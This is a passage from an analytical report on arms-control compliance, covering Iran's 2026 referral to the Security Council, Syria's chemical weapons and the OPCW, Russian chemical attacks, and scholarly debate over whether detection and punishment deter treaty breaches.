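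The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The agency's statute says the board "shall" report non-compliance, but the board had put off doing so three times since the finding of June 2025, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments behind the resolution defended the delay as a chance for Iran to cooperate. When Grossi later addressed the Council, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda. They lost because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, as Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* makes clear, but they could veto any new sanctions.

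In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* adds that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power reactor in September but no other facility. The agency's statement means that it does not know whether Iran has diverted any material. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site, Murphy reports, but does not know how much of the rest survived. Much of the stock is thought to be in tunnels at Isfahan.

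The agency also does not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant, which Iran declared only in 2025, or whether the plant works or contains nuclear material. The uranium needs so little further enrichment to reach weapons grade that even a small plant could matter. Grossi has suggested that inspectors return gradually. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections until the agency condemns the attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش*.

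### Too little punishment or the wrong kind

On one reading, governments responded to Iran too late and too gently. They took more than four years to impose the first sanctions, and Iran used the following years to build thousands of centrifuges. After 2019, the European governments held back their strongest legal penalty while Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 3.67 to 60 per cent. Supporters of the strikes can add that bombing put the known enrichment plants out of action, which sanctions had not done.

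The opposing reading is that the United States punished Iran while it was complying, and so weakened its reason to comply. The order of events supports this, since Iran kept to the limits until a year after the American exit and its large breaches all came later. But Iran might not have kept to them indefinitely, particularly once they began to expire.

Iran makes a similar argument about inspections. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that its foreign ministry blames the attacks for what others call non-compliance. The attacks cannot explain the June 2025 finding of non-compliance, which came before them and concerned much older activities. The argument is more plausible for the loss of access, because inspectors were still checking the enriched uranium until the strikes and could not do so afterwards. The Western governments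 answer that inspectors could now return safely and that Iran has no right to suspend safeguards.

Iran also has a military reason to keep inspectors out. If they found the surviving uranium and reported its location, Israel or the United States would know where to strike next. Eslami said the agency could not ask to inspect sites still under threat of attack. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is unusually severe here, because the governments demanding transparency are the same ones that bombed Iran. In November, Iran, China and Russia jointly called for credible guarantees against further attacks before verification resumes. A government hiding a weapons programme would make the same demand, so outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether Iran fears another attack or is hiding such a programme.

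The strikes therefore set back Iran's programme for an uncertain period, but they also greatly reduced what is known about what remains of it. Whether the delay was worth that loss of knowledge depends on how much enrichment equipment survived and what Iran now intends. Inspectors could help to establish only how much equipment survived.

Other governments may also compare the two countries. North Korea finished its bomb and nobody has attacked it since, while Iran stopped short of one and suffered two bombing campaigns. A frightened government could conclude that a finished weapon is worth more than it had thought, which raises G. But North Korea had artillery to protect it while it built the bomb. A state without such protection would be exposed to attack before it finished a weapon, as Iran was when Israel and the United States attacked it.

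## Syria, Russia and the ban on chemical weapons

Syria had a large chemical arsenal when the United States threatened to bomb the country in 2013. Within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by the following summer it had given up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it kept some weapons and went on using poison gas. Russia, which helped arrange Syria's disarmament deal, was later accused of violating the ban itself.

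### From declaration to the Security Council

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), the declaration must go back to 1946. Inspectors visit the declared stores to check and seal what is there. Under Article IV, they also monitor the destruction, in person and with instruments.

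The chemical industry needs a different approach, because many of its ordinary products can be turned into weapons in a step or two. The convention lists the riskiest chemicals in three schedules. Plants that handle more than set amounts of them must declare it, and the OPCW inspects a selection of these plants. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, likens this to risk-based spot checks, in contrast to the strict accounting used for nuclear material. The ban is wider than the lists and covers any toxic chemical that a state means to use as a weapon, including chlorine, which is legal for treating water.

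Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of a breach can ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also demand a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Director-General must give the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The Executive Council can block the inspection within 12 hours, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, so 11 members can prevent a block by refusing to support it.

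The accused state can still keep inspectors out of the suspect site for up to 120 hours after it receives notice, and it can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors report the facts, and the council decides whether they amount to a breach.

If they do, the council can ask the state to correct the situation by a deadline. If the state ignores the deadline, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a vote, can suspend some of the state's rights. For serious breaches, the conference can recommend collective measures, but it cannot authorise force. The council or the conference can take the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council.

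### A power that nobody has used

Trapp found that no party requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and 2019, and none is known to have done so since. Some parties did suspect others of breaking the convention. The United States, for example, repeatedly accused Iran of doing so in the convention's early years but never asked for an inspection there.

A state that suspects a breach has several reasons not to request an inspection. It has to name a site and explain its suspicions, which may expose an intelligence source. A five-day delay gives the accused state time to move equipment, and if inspectors then find nothing, the accuser looks reckless and its next accusation will be harder to believe. The accused state may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's laboratories.

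In the inspection game, these political costs raise k, the cost of an inspection. With the earlier figures, an increase in k from 1 to 4 raises the equilibrium frequency of breaches from 0.1 to 0.4. The accuser bears these costs alone, although every party gains if the inspection exposes a cheat.

The power to request a challenge inspection can deter violations even if it is never used. A government may keep forbidden work away from sites that foreign intelligence could identify, or answer a private question honestly because a formal request could follow. Trapp reports that before the Syrian war, parties generally settled their concerns bilaterally or through the council's ordinary procedures. The absence of challenge inspections could mean either that deterrence worked or that nobody believed the threat. Syria was a better test because other governments had strong grounds for suspicion after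 2013.

### Ghouta and the threat of air strikes

Syria did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, so it had not previously promised to give up chemical weapons. It had, however, joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids their use in war. In August 2012, President Obama warned that moving or using them in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line".

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held suburban area near Damascus. American intelligence put the dead at more than 1,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The Syrian government blamed the rebels. UN inspectors had arrived in Damascus three days earlier to investigate previous reports of gas attacks and were staying a few kilometres away. Whoever ordered the attack must have known that the inspectors might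 well detect it.

Obama announced that he wanted to strike Syria, but the threat soon looked doubtful. The British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Even a doubtful threat can work if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose Assad valued his arsenal at 10 and expected to lose 40 if the United States bombed him during the civil war. A 0.3 chance of being bombed would then mean an expected loss of 12, so he would do better to give up the arsenal if that prevented the bombing.

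On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate the arsenal, and Syria acceded to the convention the same day. It is hard to credit the threat of attack alone, since Russia could press Assad to accept the deal and also assure him that he would survive it. But Syria had refused for years to join the convention, and it is difficult to see why it would have changed its mind that month without that threat.

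The declared stock was mostly ingredients for nerve agents. Syria disclosed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics. Ships carried the last of the declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014, and an American crew neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals and of the 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

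### Chlorine, sarin and two rounds of strikes

In 2014, OPCW experts found gaps in Syria's declaration, and villagers in the north reported that helicopters were dropping cylinders of chlorine on their villages.

When the Executive Council approved the plan to disarm Syria, it gave the parties an unusually strong power to investigate. The OPCW had to inspect any further site that a party identified as part of the programme, unless the Director-General thought this unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The council could not stop these inspections, although it can stop a challenge inspection. According to Trapp, no party used this power either. Governments feared the political risks and worried that a failed investigation would discredit the formal procedures. Syria therefore had little reason to fear a challenge inspection, and other states could draw the same conclusion about themselves.

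The Director-General instead set up two teams with Syria's consent, one to examine the declaration and another, the Fact-Finding Mission, to establish whether attacks had happened. This got inspectors into the country quickly. But their access depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and the parties had never agreed on a standard of proof, which made the findings easier to dispute.

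The Fact-Finding Mission could not say who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint body of the OPCW and the UN to identify those responsible, and it blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks. When the council endorsed the disarmament plan in 2013, it had promised to impose measures if Syria did not comply, but these required a new vote. On 28 February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions. Under a snapback rule, Syria's protectors would have needed a majority to block them.

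Less than four weeks later, Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah. On 4 April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. The joint body found that the sarin contained impurities characteristic of the ingredients in Syria's stockpile, and it held the government responsible. Russia disputed the body's methods and vetoed the renewal of its mandate that autumn.

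Three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and before this finding, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it believed the aircraft had come from. Planes were using the base again within about a day. The OPCW has not attributed any later sarin attack to Syria, but chlorine attacks continued. Chlorine kills fewer people and its use is harder to prove, and Washington had let many chlorine attacks pass without a military response. Syria may have concluded that it could still get away with them.

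The OPCW later found that a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma, the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, on 7 April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia rejected this account. Two former OPCW inspectors also disputed it, and the organisation answered that they had not seen all the evidence. The day after the attack, the rebels agreed to leave Douma, so the government had already achieved its aim there when American, British and French missiles hit three sites linked to its chemical weapons programme on 14 April.

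*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of the Barzah research centre as one of the three targets and argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited the centre the previous November and had seen no forbidden activity. An inspection would have been lawful and might have uncovered hidden weapons. But Syria would have had five days to move them, and if the inspectors had found any, the Security Council would have faced the same Russian veto as before.

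Reports of gas attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes. The strikes may have deterred some attacks, but by then the government had recaptured most of the enclaves around Damascus and had less reason to use gas.

### Naming the culprit

With the joint body gone, the parties to the convention voted at a special conference in June 2018 to have the OPCW identify those responsible. Trapp gives the vote as 82 to 24. Russia and its supporters argued that this amounted to amending the convention and intruded on the Security Council's powers. The new Investigation and Identification Team could not punish anyone, and acting on its reports was up to the council and the conference.

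In April 2020 the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's own staff had never before formally accused a party of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. That July, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its declaration. The motion won 29 votes, one more than it needed.

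Syria took none of the three steps. In April 2021, four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Assad's government had usually been outvoted there anyway, and it still did not take the steps after the suspension.

Attribution can also help prosecutors. Investigators can pass the team's evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases, and Trapp reports that prosecutors in Germany and France had opened investigations by 2019. Unlike the suspension of a state's vote, prosecution personally threatens the people who order or carry out an attack. But while Assad was in power, his officials were safe as long as they avoided countries that might arrest them.

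### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW's May 2026 report identifies more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of them since March 2025. They had recently found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several undeclared sites. Some of the bombs were types used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

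Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said the discovery confirmed what his staff had maintained since 2014. In a statement quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, he said the old government had withheld information and had "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" the inspectors. The inspectors had known for more than a decade that the declaration was wrong, but only seven of the 26 issues they had raised were resolved by May 2026, and they could not find the bombs until a government showed them where to look. As in North Korea, inspectors could show that a declaration was false but not how much was missing.

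The delay created new dangers. The OPCW reports that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area before anyone could account for them. Former officials may know of other stores and could sell their contents to armed groups.

In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, even though Syria had not completed every step demanded in 2020. The original decision had made this a condition, but the conference relaxed it in November 2025 so that the council could take account of progress and reward the new government for opening its sites. Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told the parties that in August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, and that in early November a team had identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era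 Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

The US threat of force in 2013 achieved a great deal, though nobody can yet say what share of Syria's chemical arsenal it removed. The weapons found so far are few compared with the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared, but inspectors have not yet visited most of the suspect sites. When Syria gave up the stock that inspectors could count, it kept a reserve that they would struggle to find. Once the declared stock had left the country, Washington largely stopped threatening force, and Russia's veto ruled out UN sanctions.

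### Novichok and the war in Ukraine

Russia finished destroying its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017, under OPCW supervision. In March 2018, someone smeared a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that held the poison.

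The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the agent but did not say who had used it. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. Trapp notes that British officials hinted at an undeclared Russian programme but never formally pursued it at the OPCW as a case of non-compliance. They treated the poisoning as a crime and organised a response among allies. More than 20 countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions. Russia expelled a similar number of diplomats in return.

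In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent in his samples, and the OPCW confirmed a nerve agent of that type. The European Union imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a research institute. In October 2021, 45 countries used the convention's clarification procedure to put questions to Russia, which replied with questions of its own.

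If Russia carried out both attacks, as Western governments believe, the response to the first, in Salisbury, did not prevent the second. Governments had responded within weeks, so r, the chance of a response, was high. The weakness was the penalty, C, because Moscow could withstand expulsions and sanctions on a few individuals. Moscow may also have expected to avoid detection, since both poisons were rare and their effects might have passed for natural illness.

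Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. In October 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called it highly likely that Russia had poisoned him with the toxin epibatidine. This is a British accusation, not an OPCW finding. The same statement accuses Russia of systematically using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine.

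The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine says that Russian troops have used it thousands of times to drive soldiers out of trenches and into the line of fire. In May 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies the charges and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front, but did not identify who had used the gas or confirm chloropicrin.

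Britain, the United States and the European Union placed sanctions on Russian military units and officers responsible for chemical defence. In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the Executive Council. Neither measure was likely to change its conduct on the battlefield. Western governments had already imposed severe sanctions over the invasion, so they had few left to add for a lesser breach. In the model, the additional C is small for a violator already subject to most of the available penalties.

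Russia has no veto at the OPCW, so member states could suspend its rights by the same procedure they used against Syria, though they are not known to have tried. A suspension would probably matter as little to Russia as it did to Syria. Russia can block stronger measures with its Security Council veto or deter them with its nuclear weapons. The United States could fire missiles at a Syrian airbase with limited risk, but a strike on a Russian base could start a nuclear war.

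### The stockpiles that states did destroy

Measured by tonnage destroyed, the convention has been very successful. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it under supervision. According to EUNPDC, a European network of non-proliferation institutes, this work ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last munitions.

Destroying declared chemical weapons took far longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed. The original deadline was 2007, and the latest permitted extension ended in April 2012. Russia, Libya and the United States all missed it, but they had said in advance that they would be late, so detection was not an issue. In the decision that Trapp describes, the other parties required new timetables, regular reports and visits by council members, and deliberately avoided the convention's article on sanctions.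 They also chose not to amend the convention, because that would have made the delay lawful.

Leniency toward the states that missed their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons was reasonable because those states wanted to be rid of the weapons. The United States was spending billions of dollars to destroy old munitions safely, and it gained no military advantage from the delay. A penalty would have given these states a reason to resent the inspectors without speeding up the work.

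The total of 72,000 tonnes covers only what governments chose to declare. Libya, like Syria, did not declare everything it had. Muammar Gaddafi joined the convention and declared his stock in 2004, but after his fall in 2011 the new authorities reported hidden artillery shells filled with mustard agent.

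## Whether detection and punishment explain compliance

The histories of North Korea, Iran and Syria mostly show deterrence failing. Successes are harder to identify because a government that considers a breach and decides against it seldom leaves a public record, so it looks the same to outsiders as one that never wanted the weapon.

Governments also choose which treaties to sign. Suppose 120 states may join a treaty that bans a weapon but provides for no inspections or penalties.

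| | Join the treaty | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| States that do not want the weapon | 95 | 0 |
| States that want the weapon and build it | 5 | 20 |
| Share that build it | 5% | 100% |

The compliance rate among members is 95 per cent, although the treaty has not changed what any state does. The treaty looks even more effective when members are compared with the states outside it, all of which build the weapon. But the rate would also be 95 per cent if 40 of the 100 members wanted the weapon and fear of punishment stopped 35 of them. Social scientists call this a selection problem, because the states in a treaty differ from those outside it in ways that would affect their behaviour even without the treaty.

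### Compliance as a problem of management

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, accept that nobody can measure how well states in general keep their treaties. They ask how one would count Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They therefore adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply, and argue that it is plausible for three reasons. Officials save time by following an agreed rule instead of recalculating its value, the rule usually suits their government, which spent years negotiating it, and most officials feel bound by law.

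On this view, governments seldom break treaties deliberately. Many disputes arise because the treaty's text is ambiguous. In the early 1970s, for instance, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it worked on them, although SALT I forbade deliberate concealment from satellites. The two sides settled the matter by banning such shelters in SALT II. Some states lack the means to comply. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successors inherited promises to destroy weapons, and some could not afford to carry them out. Even the United States and West Germany, which had capable governments and wanted to control nuclear exports, failed to stop companies from supplying Iraq's weapons programme.

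Sanctions do little about such problems, and they are expensive and hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes prefer clearer procedures for disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about each party's actions. A suspected state then has to keep explaining itself, and as its excuses fail it must either comply or openly defy the treaty. They think this happened with the Krasnoyarsk radar. They also compare treaties to speed limits, which police enforce loosely because traffic can tolerate some speeding. American presidents, for example, reported a long series of Soviet violations to Congress but did not leave the treaties.

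Their evidence on nuclear weapons fits this account poorly. They report that American pressure ended plans for reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, and that parties to the NPT have dealt severely with signs of cheating. They also cite North Korea's acceptance of inspections under pressure, but North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty the same spring their article appeared. The Krasnoyarsk radar is ambiguous evidence too. Before building it, the Soviet Union had put other radars as far as 400 km from its border, and some observers thought the lack of an American reaction encouraged it to go further.

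### Enforcement and the depth of treaties

In the best-known reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suggest that states may keep their treaties because they sign only undemanding ones. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in her district rehearse 75 per cent less than before but play no more wrong notes at concerts than those in a neighbouring district. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras now play easier music.

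Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deeper treaties offer larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries whose tariffs would be 100 per cent without a treaty. If one country cheats, the other stops cooperating for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if this punishment lasts two periods. The deepest treaty that can hold cuts them by about 37 per cent, and it holds only if the injured country would never cooperate again after the other cheated.

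The threshold for deterrence shows the same pattern. Suppose the penalty C is 16 and the chance of punishment, p × r, is 0.25. If the gain from cheating on a shallow treaty is only 1, the threshold is about 0.06 and the treaty holds easily. It still holds if the gain is 4, because the threshold is 0.2. If a deeper treaty raises the gain to 16, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the same enforcement fails. A record of shallow treaties would therefore show high compliance even if enforcement were weak.

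The two schools also disagree about how well discovery alone deters cheating. Downs and colleagues quote an argument by Chayes and Chayes that a high chance of discovery lowers the expected benefit of cheating and so deters "regardless of the prospect of sanctions". This is possible when cheating costs something to attempt, but only if inspectors are very good or the attempt is expensive. If the gain is 4, the attempt costs 1 and discovery merely cancels the gain, a state complies when the chance of discovery exceeds 0.75. If discovery also always brings a penalty of 16, the required chance falls to 0.15.

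### The arms control record

The SALT agreements support the claim that states sign shallow treaties, because the limits they set required little of either side. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II required some reductions but would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

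The agreements at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain this way. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the launchers and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent. Neither treaty provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that these treaties may have demanded less than they appear to have, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons no longer existed. That is reasonable for the early 1990s, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because whenever a demanding treaty holds, someone can say that the parties must have stopped wanting the weapons. Russia's later breach of the INF Treaty, once Moscow wanted such missiles again, is better evidence for their argument.

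A treaty without a penalty clause may still carry an implicit threat. Dai, a political scientist, credits Downs and colleagues with showing that fear of punishment for a dramatic breach helped sustain some US-Soviet agreements. Each country could always respond by building more weapons.

Downs and colleagues also use the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, to show that states cheat deliberately. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. Coe and Vaynman treat battleships as easy to monitor, but a ship's weight was harder to verify than the number of ships.

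Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, although the treaty limited such conversions to 33,000. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Lawyers could argue about whether the clause applied, which is the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes describe. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

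Both schools cite the same success outside arms control. From 1954, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but captains often ignored the limits because nobody could watch them. In 1978, governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost complete. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule raised both the chance of detection and the penalty, so we cannot tell from its success which mattered more.

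The two sides of the dispute partly have different kinds of governments in mind. Roberts writes that arms controllers have learned to distinguish between securing compliance from willing states and from unwilling ones. The United States was willing to destroy its chemical weapons but missed its deadline, whereas Syria was unwilling and hid some of its chemical weapons. Inspectors often cannot tell at first which kind of state they face. Asking for an explanation and offering help is a sensible start in both cases, provided this leaves enough time for a stronger response.

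### Sanctions that deter without being used

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looks for cases in which the threat of sanctions prevented a breach. He argues that American sanctions look ineffective because they fall mainly on governments that the threat has already failed to deter. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Sixteen depend on American trade or protection and drop the idea because they fear losing that support. The other four go ahead, and sanctions do not stop them. Anyone who studies only the sanctions that the United States imposed will count four failures and no successes, although the threat deterred 16 of the 20 governments.

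Miller tested this argument with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The United States made its threat credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring sanctions. Miller finds that sanctions have since failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting them. Only governments relatively isolated from the world economy still started programmes.

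Miller's finding is the most direct statistical support for the claim that expected punishment prevents weapons programmes, but it has another possible explanation. A country under American protection has more to lose from sanctions (a higher C in the model) and less need of its own bomb (a lower G), and both favour restraint. Miller's comparison of periods before and after the threat of sanctions became credible helps to separate the two effects, but other things changed in the 1970s, including the number of states in the NPT. His study also covers states outside that treaty, so it concerns the decision to seek a bomb more than the decision to break the treaty.

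Detection plays a larger part in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), which finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, even though such programmes provide useful skills and equipment. Miller argues that civil programmes attract monitoring that can expose weapons work, and that they also make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Because the programmes raise both the chance of detection and the harm sanctions would do, the finding does not show how much monitoring would achieve alone.

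The effect of threatening sanctions also depends on what a state can expect if it complies. Miller (2019) urged governments to give prompt, meaningful relief from sanctions after a bargain, and to put nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes with the same country.

### Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu asked in a 2016 article whether the NPT itself restrains its members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had found mixed results or no significant link. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the American research institute CSIS, explains that Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked very similar on this and other measures. They estimated that non-members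 had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

Matching reduces the selection problem but cannot remove it, because governments hide their interest in the bomb. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments that secretly want a bomb have a 10 per cent chance of pursuing one in any given year, whether or not they have joined the treaty, and that other governments never pursue one. If 66.5 per cent of non-members and 11.4 per cent of members secretly wanted a bomb, the study would produce exactly the figures it reported even if the treaty had no effect. That would require a very large hidden difference between countries that look alike. According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks indicate that only a large hidden bias would reverse their finding.

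CSIS calls the result the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question. Researchers cannot assign countries to the treaty at random or observe a world without it. They also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended. Because few states have ever built a bomb, reclassifying a handful of cases can change the results.

Even if the whole effect is real, it can't be attributed to deterrence alone. Treaty members accept inspections and risk punishment, but they also gain access to civil nuclear technology and have reason to believe that their neighbours are not building bombs. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that defenders of the treaty credit domestic politics as well as better information about other states.

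### Attacks on nuclear facilities

Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps studied the harshest response, military attack, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack, or to seriously consider it, when the two states had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

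These results help predict when a threat of force is believable, but they do not show that threats deter. States with violent enemies are the most likely to face an attack, and they also have strong reasons to want a bomb, so a high r and a high G tend to occur together. A simple comparison could therefore find more nuclear programmes among threatened states even if every threat made a programme somewhat less likely.

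Kreps and Fuhrmann found in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) that some bombing strikes had delayed the target's nuclear programme. Strikes can also backfire. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, while Iraq was a party to the NPT and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit himself to a secret weapons programme that had not existed in that form before. If so, bombing an inspected reactor encouraged weapons work that inspectors could not see.

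### Versailles and three other failures

In a 2018 comparison for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, Koch and colleagues took the opposite approach from the statistical studies. They followed four undisputed breaches for a decade or more each and asked the same 12 questions about all of them, including what the violator hoped to gain, whether it had signed willingly, and how united the enforcers were. The cases are Germany under the Treaty of Versailles from 1919 to 1935, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea from 1992 to 2009.

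The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany, and Allied troops occupied the Rhineland. In 1920 and 1921, the Allies threatened to occupy the industrial Ruhr also, and each time Germany accepted their demands on disarmament. But its army went on evading the treaty, partly by training airmen and tank crews in the Soviet Union. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the army's secret dealings with Moscow in December 1926, and the German government fell that month after a furious debate in parliament. The Allies nevertheless withdrew their inspectors at the end of January 1927. In June 1935, three months after Hitler had openly rejected the limits, Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35 per cent as large as its own.

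Koch and colleagues trace Germany's evasion to how the First World War ended. Germany had become a democracy, but the Allies had not invaded it, and much of its military leadership remained in place. Many Germans denied that they had lost or that the treaty was legitimate, and civilian leaders either sympathised with the army or were too weak to control it. West Germany accepted disarmament far more readily after total defeat in 1945. Koch and colleagues judge that the threat of occupation was the most effective sanction in the short term, though it may have deepened German resentment later.

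They conclude from the four cases that authoritarian governments and those that sign under duress are more likely to cheat, and that bilateral treaties are generally easier to enforce. But a sample made up entirely of breaches cannot establish how likely any kind of government is to cheat. In the invented treaty above, such a sample would include the five members that cheated and none of the 95 that complied. Even if all five were dictatorships, we would need to know how many of the 95 were too before concluding that dictatorships cheat more. The claim about bilateral treaties rests mainly on Krasnoyarsk, the only purely bilateral case and the only peaceful success.

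Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may seem skewed, but reply that few arms control agreements have avoided violation altogether. This reply is incomplete, because a treaty that one member breaks may still restrain the others or limit how far the violator goes. The German army, for example, was still close to its legal size when Hitler took power in 1933. The case studies are better evidence of how deterrence fails once a government has decided to cheat. They can trace the order of events and sometimes use the violator's own records, which a statistical study of many countries rarely does.

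### Evidence for each link

The statistical evidence is strongest for penalties. Miller found that states vulnerable to American sanctions are less likely to start nuclear programmes, and the Leipzig experiment on theft offers weaker evidence that penalties deter. The statistical evidence for detection is indirect, because it comes from civil nuclear programmes and NPT membership, which bring closer monitoring but also change a country's incentives in other ways.

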